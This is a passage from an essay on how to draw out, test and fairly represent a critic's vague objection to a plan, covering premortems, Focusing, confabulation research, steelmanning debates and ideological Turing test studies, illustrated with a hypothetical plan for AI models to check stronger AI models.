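Other critics could say what is wrong but feel awkward about saying it in front of the people who made the plan. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a meeting in which the leader announces that the project has already failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all. Because everyone has been asked to find faults, nobody looks disloyal for doing so.

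Klein describes a session about software for military planners. A team member who had said nothing in the long opening meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. For the checking plan, the leader might say that the company trusted the fifth model and found out two years later that its work had been wrong throughout. The critic who had managed to say only "this just moves the hard part" might then write, "By the third model, our reviewers were signing off reports they couldn't follow."

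Klein's article claims that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". This overstates the 1989 experiment behind the figure, by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. *The premortem*, a review of the research, points out that they counted the reasons people gave but did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

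Later experiments have mostly measured confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic, and the premortem lowered their confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) had 53 students evaluate a university's response to a security breach. Students who imagined that the response had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, groups and individuals did about equally well. These results don't show whether the lower confidence was more accurate, since a premortem might also lower confidence in an excellent plan.

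The best test of quality is *How to Catch a Black Swan*, a dissertation that compared the premortem with ordinary brainstorming. Teams of four to six, drawn from 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, each had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The researchers had based the plan on a real project, so they knew which unforeseen problems it had run into. Judges who did not know which technique a team had used rated its risks for creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams produced more risks that scored well on both, and they found more of the problems that had occurred. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only about twenty teams and one scenario.

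*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), a larger set of studies with 2,345 people, found a side effect. Participants predicted basketball results, managed fantasy football teams, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less confident, but they also blamed more of the failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and did no more than others to improve their results. They were explaining their own failures, so the bias may be weaker in a critic explaining somebody else's. It could be strong in the proponent, who will find it easier to blame a competitor for forcing the team to hurry than to admit never having worked out who would check the checker.

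A premortem also starts from the assumption that the plan failed. Most people can give a few reasons for a failure when asked, even if the plan has no flaw or never made them uneasy. The critic still has to pick out the reasons that were behind the original objection.

### Focusing

Eugene Gendlin, a philosopher and psychologist who worked with Carl Rogers at the University of Chicago, developed a way for people to work out for themselves what is bothering them. He noticed that therapy clients who got better often paused and groped for words, as if checking what they said against something they felt but hadn't yet described. In *Focusing* (1978), he turned this into a procedure. You set other concerns aside and attend to the whole unease, including how it feels in the body, without analysing it. You wait for a word, phrase or image that might describe it, then compare that with the feeling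 to see whether it fits. The right description brings a small, noticeable sense of relief, which a wrong one doesn't. Then you ask what about the situation makes it feel that way.

Gendlin gives the example of a traveller who feels that they have forgotten something. The traveller remembers failing to tell a friend that they couldn't come to her party. This is true, but the feeling goes away only when they remember the photographs they had meant to bring. The critic of the checking plan could search in a similar way. They might first try "It's too rushed", which is true but doesn't change the feeling, and then "They might be lying to us", which isn't right either. When they try "By then nobody in the building would know", they immediately think "yes, that's it".

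The example shows that a critic can offer a true criticism of a plan that has nothing to do with why they objected. But only the critic can tell whether a phrase fits, and a well-turned phrase, like a restatement, can bring relief without being accurate. Most of the research on Focusing comes from psychotherapy. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Antonio Pascual-Leone and Nikita Yeryomenko found that clients who spoke more from this kind of inner attention had somewhat better results. Feeling better after therapy is very different from correctly identifying a flaw in a plan, so Focusing is best treated as a source of phrases to test by other means.

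### When people make up their reasons

All these methods assume that the critic has a reason that can be found. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgements and, when asked for a reason, give one that sounds likely. In their best-known demonstration, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was best. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 percent the pair on the far left, but they explained their choices by the knit or feel of the fabric. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

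The demonstration shows that an invented reason can seem real, both to the person giving it and to everybody else. It doesn't show that people invent reasons when they have real ones, because the shoppers had no good reason to find.

Giving reasons can also change the judgement. Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Students who simply rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55. Among students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the average was 0.11. Wilson and Schooler thought these students had based their ratings on whatever was easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam was. A critic pressed for arguments might do the same and drop a sound objection because the reasons that come to mind are weak.

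A study of 49 students is weak evidence, but Schooler had earlier found that people who describe a face they have seen are then worse at recognising it, and that effect has held up. In 2014 many laboratories repeated the experiment with a video of a bank robbery. Correct identifications fell by about 16 percentage points when people described the robber shortly before seeing a line-up, and by about four points when they described him earlier.

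Choice blindness is more worrying for anyone who interviews critics. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in Sweden showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. In the rest, they defended a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg repeated the trick with a questionnaire about moral issues, secretly reversing two of the statements people had responded to. Sixty-nine percent of people accepted at least one of the reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. A later experiment on political opinions in Argentina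 found that people were much easier to fool about views they held weakly or without confidence, and vague objections are often views of this kind.

The way a listener asks makes a difference. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with the faces, but for some choices a trained interviewer first helped people describe, moment by moment, how they had chosen. With this help, they noticed the swap 80 percent of the time. Like Klein, the interviewer asked what had happened and left explanations until later. The study was small, and remembering which face you chose is easier than knowing why you chose it, but it is the best evidence that careful questions about a particular case can help keep people from making up reasons.

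### Judgements that seem to have no reason

Psychologists have argued for more than twenty years over whether people sometimes hold a judgement with no reason behind it. In an unpublished study from 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy told people about Julie and Mark, a college-age brother and sister who decide to have sex once. The siblings use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most participants said it was wrong. When they mentioned inbreeding or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. Many ended by saying they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong, which Haidt and his colleagues called moral dumbfounding. The share who thought Julie and Mark's actions were acceptable rose only from 20 percent at the start to 32 percent by the end.

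In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) suspected that people had good reasons, which the interviewer had refused to accept. In the story nobody comes to harm, but when Royzman and colleagues asked, people tended not to believe this, and doubted in particular that the relationship would survive unharmed. An interviewer could still make them look dumbfounded, because it seems rude or slow to repeat a reason that the interviewer has already dismissed. The researchers then set aside everyone who doubted that the act was harmless or who thought that breaking a moral norm for fun was wrong in itself. Four of the 53 participants still seemed dumbfounded, and only one did after the researchers pointed out the inconsistencies in their answers.

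McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020), in *Reasons or rationalizations*, replied that agreeing with a reason a researcher offers doesn't show that the reason was behind the judgement. They also noted that the follow-up interviews put people under the same social pressure that Royzman and colleagues blamed for dumbfounding. McHugh and colleagues asked people to explain their judgement in their own words first, and counted a reason only if the person gave it unprompted and later endorsed it. In a second study, people also had to apply the idea of harm consistently in other situations. Few met all the requirements, and a good number still admitted to having no reason.

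Other work suggests that the answer depends on how and when people are asked. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were at a loss much less often when justifying a judgement of the person who committed a harmless but offensive act than when justifying a judgement of the act itself. Haidt and Björklund reported that occupying people's minds with another task made them more dumbfounded without changing their verdicts. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of lecture notes, cites a 2023 study by McHugh's group as further evidence. A critic who goes blank at the end of a long meeting may do better the next morning, or when asked what kind of company would adopt such a plan.

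Both sides have a point, but meeting McHugh's requirements is stronger evidence that people have a reason than failing them is evidence that they don't. The nurses couldn't give their reasons unprompted either, and they were right about the babies. Royzman's criticism applies directly to arguments about plans. A proponent who tells the critic to "assume the trusted model really is trustworthy" may be ruling out exactly what the critic doubts. If the critic then falls silent, it may be out of politeness rather than because the doubt is resolved.

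### Telling a found reason from an invented one

Before asking for reasons, the listener can ask how strongly the critic objects and write the answer down, since giving reasons may change it. The listener should also note who mentioned each reason first. If the critic of the checking plan says "nobody could tell whether the report was right" while describing the meeting about the fourth model, that counts for more than if the proponent says it and the critic agrees.

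The next check is whether the critic's reason correctly predicts their verdict on cases they haven't considered. Suppose the company proposes a long chain of ever stronger models that write mathematical proofs, with a simple program that people trust to check every step. If the critic's reason is the real one, this plan shouldn't bother them, despite the chain. They should object, though, to a plan with no chain, in which one model advises the company's directors on matters that nobody there can assess. If the critic dislikes the first plan and has no problem with the second, something about chains probably bothers them, and the reason they gave is at best part of their objection.

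Critics can pass this test with an invented reason, because someone who has just stated a principle will try to live up to it. Judgements they made before the conversation are harder to adjust to fit the reason. The listener can ask which similar plans the critic approved or opposed in the past, and look at what they wrote at the time. If the critic objects that nobody can assess the reports, but approved two earlier schemes with the same problem, they need to explain why. The earlier schemes may have differed from this one in a way neither person has noticed yet, so the listener can ask about that next.

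## Steelmanning: answering a stronger version of the objection

A critic can know their real reason for objecting to a plan and still argue it badly. A listener who thinks of a better argument for the same conclusion can answer the better argument instead. People call this steelmanning, a play on "straw man".

### How it differs from its neighbours

People often confuse steelmanning an objection with restating it. The critic decides whether a restatement is accurate, but may not recognise a steelmanned version, which the listener has tried to make stronger. Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, points out that some writers use "steel man" for Dennett's advice to restate a view before criticising it, although that advice asks only for a fair and clear account.

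Philosophers also have a principle of charity. *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation* (Stevens, 2025) describes it as a rule for interpreting arguments. An interpreter should assume the other person is offering a stronger reason rather than a weaker one wherever the wording and background make that plausible, even if the interpreter's first impression was different. Donald Davidson's version, from the philosophy of language, is that nobody could start to interpret a stranger's unknown language without assuming that the stranger is mostly right about the world around them.

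*Against Steelmanning* (Clint, 2018) distinguishes steelmanning from charitable interpretation, which means choosing among the things a speaker could have meant. A person who steelmans changes the argument whether or not it was ambiguous.

One opposite of steelmanning, besides the straw man, is the "weak man", which Aikin and Casey (2014) describe in *Don't Feed The Trolls*. Someone picks out the other side's worst argument, refutes it and implies that the rest are no better. They may quote that argument accurately. The remedy is often to look up a better critic, which takes less invention than building a better argument.

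| Practice | What the listener does | Response to "this just moves the hard part somewhere else" |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | Says what the critic thinks and invites corrections | "You think we won't know whether the checker is right. What have I left out?" |
| Charity | Picks the most reasonable meaning the words allow | Takes "the hard part" to mean judging the models' work, not paying for it |
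| Steelmanning | Builds a better argument for the critic's conclusion | "The checker may make the same mistakes as the model it checks." |
| Straw man | Substitutes a worse argument | "So you think no AI can ever check another." |
| Weak man | Answers the feeblest critic | "Someone in sales says computers can't be trusted, which is silly." |

### Where the word and the practice came from

The earliest use of the word that Clint found was from late 2012, in an essay on statistics by Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford. The practice is older, because in 2008 the blogger Steven Kaas wrote that someone who only wants to be on the right side of a dispute can simply refute an opponent, but anyone "interested in producing truth" will repair the opponent's case first. Kaas compared the opposing argument to a monster and thought that winning also meant defeating the worst thing anyone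 could build from its corpse.

Philosophers of argument had made many of these points decades earlier. According to Stevens's survey, Michael Scriven recommended charity in a 1976 textbook, partly because early criticism of a badly worded argument can make people abandon a promising idea. Jonathan Adler argued in 1981 that testing an argument in its strongest form is more likely to expose a flaw in the reasoning itself. By then, Ralph Johnson and Trudy Govier had begun to worry that a generous interpreter might produce an argument its author would not recognise.

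### The case for repairing the critic's argument

The fullest defence of Kaas's advice comes from Zack M. Davis, writing on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. The argument in Davis (2024), *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, runs roughly as follows:

1. The listener wants to find out whether the plan will work. What the critic believes matters only as far as it helps with that.
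2. People sometimes argue a sound point badly.
3. A listener who refutes the bad argument and stops there learns nothing about the sound point.
4. The listener can sometimes see how to repair the argument, because they know things the critic doesn't.

The listener should therefore repair the argument first and then answer it.

Davis couldn't state the case for Islam or extrasensory perception well enough to pass as a believer, and thinks this is basically fine because there are strong reasons to doubt both and time is limited. Davis also doesn't want critics to have to master Davis's own views before pointing out a mistake, because that would make mistakes harder to report.

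For the last step, Davis compares arguments to computer code. When a colleague suggests a change to a program, the programmer often accepts it with alterations. Each of them knows something the other doesn't, the code improves, and nobody takes offence. This is so routine that programmers have no special name for it.

The comparison works best when the critic has supplied something to edit. A colleague's suggested code is complete, and the programmer can run the altered version to see whether it works. A critic who says "this just moves the hard part somewhere else" is more like a colleague who says something in the file looks off. The programmer may find and fix a real bug without ever learning what the colleague had noticed.

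### The case against

Davis was replying to Rob Bensinger, who then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, Bensinger (2022) accepts that steelmanning is useful for thinking up new arguments but doesn't want it to be a standard part of disagreements. Bensinger would rather people try to learn about the subject itself, look for the beliefs that would change their minds, and aim to pass each other's ideological Turing test (ITT), which means stating an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as the people who hold it.

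Bensinger argues that what someone believes is a question of fact, so a listener who swaps in a more sensible belief gets it wrong. The swap also makes it harder for anyone to notice the original mistake and learn from it. He thinks the term "charity" is worse than "steelmanning" because people use it both for being friendly and for being accurate about what others think. These can conflict, since the accurate reading of an opponent is sometimes the less plausible one.

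Bensinger's post also collects remarks by two people whose arguments had been steelmanned. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in 2017 that he found it very unsatisfying to engage with steelmanned versions of his arguments, "which rarely resemble my actual views". Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, argued that if the other person has a good argument, the listener's attempt to improve it usually makes it weaker, and if they don't have one, it is false to pretend that they do. He thought a listener who wants to search for better arguments should do so without involving the other person.

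Yudkowsky allowed some exceptions. Someone who knows quantum mechanics only from a garbled popular account should imagine what a competent physicist might say before dismissing the theory. A listener can also offer a steelman to reveal their own assumptions. Or they can grant the other person's conclusion for a different reason, as long as they are ready to hear that the original reason matters to what comes next.

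Clint adds that steelmanning is presumptuous because the listener assumes they can already rank the arguments for a position. But an argument can look weak until somebody tries to refute it and fails. Clint also asks why the other person needs to be there at all if the listener is going to choose which argument to answer.

These objections don't undermine most of Davis's argument. People do argue sound points badly, and refuting only the bad version teaches the listener little. But the last step is weak, because a listener may be able to build a stronger argument without being able to tell whether it still makes the critic's point.

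### A good answer to the wrong objection

In another version of the earlier exchange, the critic has again said only that the checking plan moves the hard part somewhere else. This time, the proponent looks for the strongest related argument instead of restating the objection. The proponent finds a well-known one, that the checking model may share the errors of the model it checks.

That is a serious objection. Suppose the stronger model's work contains 100 faults and the checker misses one in ten at random. Ten faults get through, and a second, independent checker would cut that to one. But if 40 of the faults come from misunderstandings that all the models share, the first checker misses those 40 and about six of the others. A second checker would still leave about 40.

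The proponent answers it well. The company separately gives the two models a thousand problems whose answers it knows. The stronger model gets 10 percent wrong and the checker gets 20 percent wrong. If their errors were unrelated, they would fail on about 20 of the same problems, and they actually share 23 failures. The proponent reports that the models share few errors beyond what chance would produce.

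The critic agrees that this was worth finding out but doesn't like the plan any better. They were worried that, at some point in the chain, people will no longer be able to tell a correct report from a mistaken one. A checker that doesn't share the mistakes of the system it checks will still make others. The trial doesn't address this worry, since the company could run it only because people already knew the answers.

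The steelman was checkable, and the company checked it. But it wasn't faithful, because the critic had never made that objection, and it wasn't decisive, because a good result didn't change the critic's verdict. An unfaithful steelman can occasionally be decisive. The critic might have said, "I hadn't thought of shared errors, and if they share many I'd oppose the plan for that reason alone." The proponent would then have found a second objection without answering the first.

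A strong version of an objection can replace the real one more thoroughly than a weak version would. If the proponent had answered the claim that "no AI can ever check another", the critic would have protested at once, and others in the room would have seen why. But after the trial, the minutes record that the critic raised a concern and the company tested it, so a critic who is still unhappy seems to be changing their objection. Stevens notes that people find it harder to reject a generous distortion than a hostile one, because the listener was trying to help and may resent the correction.

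### "This is my version. Is it yours?"

The proponent can avoid most of this by saying whose argument it is. For example, they could say, "The strongest objection I can think of is that the checker shares the other model's errors. Is that your objection too?"

If the critic says no, the proponent still has a useful objection to look into and writes it down under their own name, but the critic's objection stays open. The proponent can then ask how the two objections differ, and the critic may say, "Even if its errors were completely different, we wouldn't spot them." If the critic says yes, the proponent should still check that the objection is decisive before running any trial. They can ask, "If we find that they share very few errors, will you support the plan?"

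Addison (2023), in *In favor of steelmanning*, recommends the same openness. For Addison, a steelman is the version of somebody else's idea that the person building it finds strongest, which Addison compares to fan fiction. In Addison's example, a friend tells a lonely person who doesn't much like dogs to get one. The friend talks mostly about how joyful dogs are, which doesn't appeal to the listener, but also mentions that a dog makes the house feel less empty. The listener thinks about that and decides to get a cat. The friend never argued for a cat and might not approve, but the listener has learned something. Addison advises trying to understand the other person during the conversation and playing with their ideas afterwards, but admits to often stopping at the steelman because understanding is harder.

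Davis concedes that people who think they are improving an argument may be making it worse. In that case, Davis would ask them to state the other person's view first, but sees this as a remedy for unusually bad conversations. In a later comment, Davis complained that the forum's advice had reversed between 2008 and 2017 only because Yudkowsky and Karnofsky were "on record" against steelmanning. That is unfair to Yudkowsky, who gave his reasons in the message in which he opposed it.

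The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Davis and Addison describe how to learn about the world from what somebody says, while Bensinger and Karnofsky focus on finding out what that person thinks. Both sides offer only their own experience as evidence of how often a steelman misses the original point. For vague objections, though, Bensinger's order of work is better, because the proponent could have thought of the shared-errors objection without the critic's help, but only the critic can explain what the critic has noticed.

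Stevens reaches a similar order by distinguishing two kinds of charity. "Egocentric" charity means looking for a reading that the listener finds strong, and "emic" charity means looking for one that shows why the argument seems strong to the critic. Listeners who rely on the egocentric kind can end up admiring their own argument, while those who rely on the emic kind may understand the critic thoroughly but never ask whether the critic is right, which treats the critic as somebody to study. Stevens recommends understanding the argument from the critic's side first, then looking for a way it could also be a reason for the listener. If that would require changing the argument, the listener has found an objection to it. Stevens allows that the reverse order may work too, where the listener offers their own version and learns from the critic's response. That suits a critic who can say little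 until they have something to reject.

### When generosity to one side is unfair to the other

Aikin and Casey call an over-generous reconstruction an "iron man", and they approve of some of them. In one of their examples, a student says that John Rawls's "original position", in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they are, seems impossible because nobody could know what they would want. The professor replies that this is an interesting point about how social relations make us who we are. The student hadn't meant that, but now sees how to improve the thought.

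Other steelmen do harm, usually to a third person. According to Aikin and Casey, the journalist Lesley Stahl asked the Republican politician Eric Cantor how his party's opposition to tax rises fitted with the fact that Ronald Reagan had raised taxes. Cantor denied that Reagan had. A blogger defended Cantor by arguing that Reagan's tax cuts had outweighed the increases, which is much easier to defend but isn't what Cantor said. Stahl, who had her facts right, now appeared to be mistaken. Marcin Lewiński calls this the paradox of charity, because a generous reading of one side in an argument makes the other side look worse.

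Aikin and Casey give four conditions, any of which can make an iron man a fallacy:

- The improved argument is unlikely to be relevant or to succeed.
- Repairing and answering it would take more time than people have, while clearer issues are waiting.
- Answering this speaker would encourage more badly made arguments.
- The repair makes earlier critics look as though they were attacking a straw man.

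The last condition matters most to a critic of a plan, because colleagues can steelman the plan as well as the objection. One of them might say, "Obviously the company would keep some problems with known answers at every stage," even though the plan doesn't say this. If everyone treats this as what the proponent meant all along, the critic seems to have misread the plan, when the critic actually found a gap and a colleague proposed a way to fill it. The fair response is to change the written plan and credit the objection.

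A proponent can also demand charity instead of answering an objection. Stevens, drawing on work by Lockard, describes how saying "you're being uncharitable" lets someone dismiss an objection without showing what is wrong with it. The objector then has to work out how the argument could be defended, and looks dim or mean if they can't. Telling a critic to steelman the plan before objecting has much the same effect, and is hardest on people who were already struggling to explain what bothers them.

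### What experiments can say so far

No published experiment appears to have tested steelmanning directly, by having listeners strengthen a real person's objection and then asking that person whether the stronger version was still what they meant. Psychologists have studied some related techniques.

Younis had 600 people, 200 in each of three experiments, read two speakers' short arguments about which of two charities deserved a donation. The second speaker accurately restated the first speaker's case, misrepresented it or didn't mention it, and then argued for the other charity. On seven-point scales, readers rated the speaker who misrepresented the case 0.39 points less trustworthy and 0.74 points less reasonable than the accurate one. But they trusted the accurate speaker no more than the one who skipped the restatement. None of the speakers improved the opponent's argument, so the results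 don't show how readers would judge that kind of distortion.

*Social perspective-taking as a catalyst to building common ground*, by Li Li Hwangpo and colleagues, comes closer to steelmanning because the speaker had to guess the other side's reasons. According to Silicon Canals, 558 Americans gave their opinion on compulsory climate education and then read a post by an invented teacher who disagreed. In one version, the teacher first set out arguments that the reader might hold and called them valid. Readers thought this version much fairer than the bare counter-argument, by 1.37 standard deviations, although it also contained more of their own side's case. It had no detectable extra effect on their opinions. The researchers' measure combined how hard the teacher seemed to try with how accurate the teacher seemed, so readers may have given credit for effort alone. A proponent who visibly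 tries to strengthen someone's objection could therefore earn the same credit even if it isn't the objection the person meant.

The way people build an opposing argument can affect how open they are to it. In an experiment published in 2019 by Rhia Catapano, Zakary Tormala and Derek Rucker, 484 people wrote an argument that someone on the other side of the universal health care debate might give. Half of them first imagined that person's life and interests. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Putting Yourself in Their Shoes May Make You Less Open*, this half were less receptive to the opposing view and changed their own views less than the rest, and a repeat with 998 people gave the same result. Catapano explained that they wrote arguments the other side might really use, but that those arguments appealed to the other side's values rather than their own.

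This supports Addison's view that people learn more from a version built to their own taste, at least if learning means becoming more open to an idea. It also supports Karnofsky's complaint, because the version that makes a listener more open may be the one least like the critic's own view. Neither experiment measured whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate.

### Asking a language model for the strongest version

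A proponent who asks a language model to strengthen an objection will probably get a familiar argument. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared the main arguments in essays by people and by models from several companies across 195 *New York Times* debates. Within a debate, 65.3 percent of the people's arguments appeared only once, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'. The models kept repeating the same few arguments, and 77 percent of theirs substantially overlapped with something a person had written in the same debate. In a second set of longer essays, 78.6 percent of the people's arguments appeared only once, compared with 18.4 percent of the models'.

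The models in that comparison were writing ordinary essays, and a more demanding request might produce more variety. But a vague objection gives a model little to work from, so the model is likely to repeat what critics usually say about similar plans, which for the checking plan could well be shared errors. The proponent can ask the model for several versions of the objection that rest on different claims, show them to the critic as the model's guesses, and include "none of these" as a choice.

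## The ideological Turing test: stating the objection as its holders would

In the ideological Turing test (ITT), which Bensinger prefers to steelmanning, someone states a view they reject as if they believed it, alongside people who do believe it. The pretender passes if judges can't tell which one they are. The judges aren't told who wrote each statement. When a proponent instead writes out the objection and asks the critic "Is that yours?", the critic knows who wrote it and may say yes to be polite.

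The name comes from Alan Turing's test for machines, in which a judge converses with a person and a computer. The computer passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which.

### Caplan's challenge to Krugman

The libertarian economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test in a June 2011 post for the economics website Econlib. He was responding to an interview in which the liberal economist Paul Krugman said that liberals can explain what conservatives think, because they listen, but that conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Caplan found this claim self-congratulatory but thought it could be tested.

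Caplan proposed joining five liberals with social science doctorates in a chat room. Liberal readers would question the six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers as judges. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman. He argued that nobody can get a doctorate in economics from a leading university without learning the Keynesian arguments Krugman favours, whereas many people get one without learning any libertarian arguments.

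The judges have to come from the side that the pretender is imitating. One of Caplan's readers suspected that a liberal posing as a conservative would fool other liberals much more easily than conservatives. Judges will also suspect some of the real liberals in the chat room, so if half the judges think Caplan is a fake, that means little until we know how many thought the same of the others. The judges also mustn't know who is who. When Caplan asked for rough attempts a few days later, a reader complained in the comments at Econlib (2011) that the writers had signed their names, so everybody already knew their politics.

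The idea caught on "in certain circles", according to Noahpinion's *Against Ideological Turing Test* (2014). People often run the test with essays, which are easier to organise than a chat room. The Alignment Forum's *Ideological Turing Test* describes a version in which an audience reads essays for and against something and guesses which ones real advocates wrote. The drawback is that the audience can't ask questions, though not all questioning is useful. *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument* notes that anger is easy to fake, because in a fight you only need to respond to the last thing the other person said.

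Caplan thought the test could also help show who is right. He argued that a position is less likely to be correct if people who can explain it well still reject it, and more likely to be correct if almost everyone who learns to explain it ends up agreeing. This inference is shaky, because people who are drawn to a view are also more likely to study it. Caplan also thought the criterion imperfect, "especially for highly idiosyncratic views", and one critic's unease about one plan may be such a view.

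Caplan's post also fell slightly short of the skill he was recommending. As a reader pointed out, he left out the opening words of Krugman's remark, "In my experience with these things", and the omission made an impression sound like a general law.

### Hawks and doves

The psychologists Dawes, Singer and Lemons had published a similar test in 1972, almost forty years earlier. Caplan's later Bet On It post, *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test*, quotes Clark McCauley's account of the study. The psychologists asked students who supported the Vietnam War (hawks) and students who opposed it (doves) to write statements that a typical hawk on campus would endorse, and others that a typical dove would. A second group of hawks then accepted or rejected the hawk statements, and a second group of doves did the same with the dove statements.

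Hawks rejected as too extreme 16 of the 40 statements that doves had written for them, but they also rejected 11 of the 40 that other hawks had written. Doves rejected 9 of 40 statements by hawks and 8 of 40 by fellow doves. So doves exaggerated how extreme hawks were, though by much less than the 16 rejections alone would suggest, and hawks hardly exaggerated how extreme doves were.

Dawes and his colleagues suggested two reasons why people might see their opponents as more extreme than they are. People may overlook signs of moderation because such information is harder to take in, or they may exaggerate because an extreme position is easier to dismiss. Caplan added that a well-designed ideological Turing test removes the temptation to exaggerate, because describing your opponents' position more accurately makes your rejection of it more believable.

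### Pretending to be a Democrat or a Republican

*Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, published in Experimental History, reports the largest test of the kind Caplan had in mind, in which judges try to spot the fakes. Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols ran the test in 2019 and published the results years later. They asked 902 American Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words beginning either "I'm a Democrat because" or "I'm a Republican because". They assigned the openings at random, so about half the writers had to pretend. Writers earned a bonus if most readers believed them. Another 746 partisans each read 16 statements, some real and some fake, and earned more the more they judged correctly.

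Readers from both parties did no better than chance at telling real partisans from imitators, and they judged their own side's statements no more accurately than the other side's. The imitators also sounded just as partisan as the real partisans. Strong partisans were as good as moderates at imitating their opponents, and having friends and relatives in the other party made little or no difference.

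Both sides passed, but partly because the judges were poor. They called too many statements real, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. A statistical model trained on the statements identified about 70 percent correctly, so the fakes differed from the real ones in ways the judges missed. The task was also easy, because anybody who follows American news knows which party supports abortion rights and which wants less immigration, and that is enough to fill 100 words. One reader of the results objected that this wasn't really a Turing test, because judges need to be able to ask "why do you think this?" Mastroianni agreed that questions might expose the pretenders, but thought they might also make everybody look suspicious.

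Writers' predictions of how often they would fool readers were right on average, but those who expected to fool the most readers were no more successful than the rest. A proponent's confidence that they could argue the critic's side is therefore weak evidence that they can.

Mastroianni also mentions a study by Mike Yeomans in which people were bad at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare, the 2010 US health care law. Mastroianni suggests the result may depend on the issue, or on whether people list arguments or write a whole statement.

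### How the pass mark decides the result

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, measured how far people on the imitated side agreed with what the imitators wrote, rather than asking judges to spot fakes. They recruited 600 writers, 100 from each side of three British debates: veganism, Covid vaccines and Brexit. Each writer gave three reasons that someone on their own side might offer and three that someone on the other side might. Another 1,200 people, who didn't know which side had written the reasons, then each rated their agreement with 60 of them, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

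Brand and colleagues set two pass marks in advance. To pass the absolute mark, an imitation needed a rating of 6 or 7, meaning "agree" or "strongly agree". To pass the relative mark, it needed a rating at least as high as the average for genuine reasons, rounded to the nearest whole point.

| Writers | View they imitated | Average rating, imitations | Average rating, genuine reasons | Passed, relative mark | Passed, absolute mark |
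|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Against veganism | 4.46 | 4.49 | 71% | 32% |
| Non-vegans | For veganism | 5.81 | 6.00 | 71% | 71% |
| Vaccine supporters | Against vaccines | 5.00 | 5.57 | 54% | 49% |
| Vaccine opponents | For vaccines | 5.21 | 5.96 | 54% | 54% |
| Leavers | Against Brexit | 4.88 | 5.12 | 64% | 46% |
| Remainers | For Brexit | 4.97 | 5.23 | 66% | 44% |

Vegans seem to understand non-vegans badly by the absolute mark, passing less than half as often as non-vegans do, but the two groups do equally well by the relative mark. The results differ because non-vegans are lukewarm about their own side's reasons. They rated the genuine ones 4.49 on average, which rounds to 4, or "neither agree nor disagree", so a vegan's imitation passed the relative mark as long as the non-vegan reading it didn't disagree. Vegans rated one another's reasons 6 on average, so a non-vegan's imitation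 needed their full agreement to pass by either mark.

The relative mark is fairer, because nobody should have to sound more convincing than the people they are imitating. But it was too easy to reach in this study, because non-vegans rated the reasons for veganism at 4.55 on average, slightly above the reasons against it. A vegan who wrote down their own reasons would have done about as well as one who imitated a non-vegan perfectly. Ratings of agreement can reveal understanding only when a group clearly prefers its own reasons to the other side's.

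The researchers also helped the imitators by putting everything into the first person and removing insults. One writer had described vaccine opponents as idiots, but raters saw only "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me". In Caplan's chat room, that writer would soon have been exposed as an imitator. Brand and colleagues leave open whether pass rates of 54 to 71 percent are surprisingly good or bad.

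### Kinder views, and minds that change

People who passed also thought better of their opponents, but the size of the difference again depends on the mark. On veganism, about 70 percent of those who passed the absolute mark disagreed that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44 percent of those who failed it. By the relative mark, the figures were 58 and 56 percent. Most of those who passed the absolute mark were non-vegans, who have less reason to call their opponents immoral than vegans do, so much of the larger gap may reflect diet rather than understanding. On Brexit, 41 percent of those who passed and 38 percent of those who failed disagreed that their opponents were ignorant. The vaccine writers had not answered these questions.

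Writers who often discussed the subject with people who disagreed were no more likely to pass, and if anything did slightly worse on vaccines. Brand and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that such discussions may push people further apart, or that people may report them inaccurately. Either way, proponents can't assume that arguing with dozens of critics has taught them what critics think.

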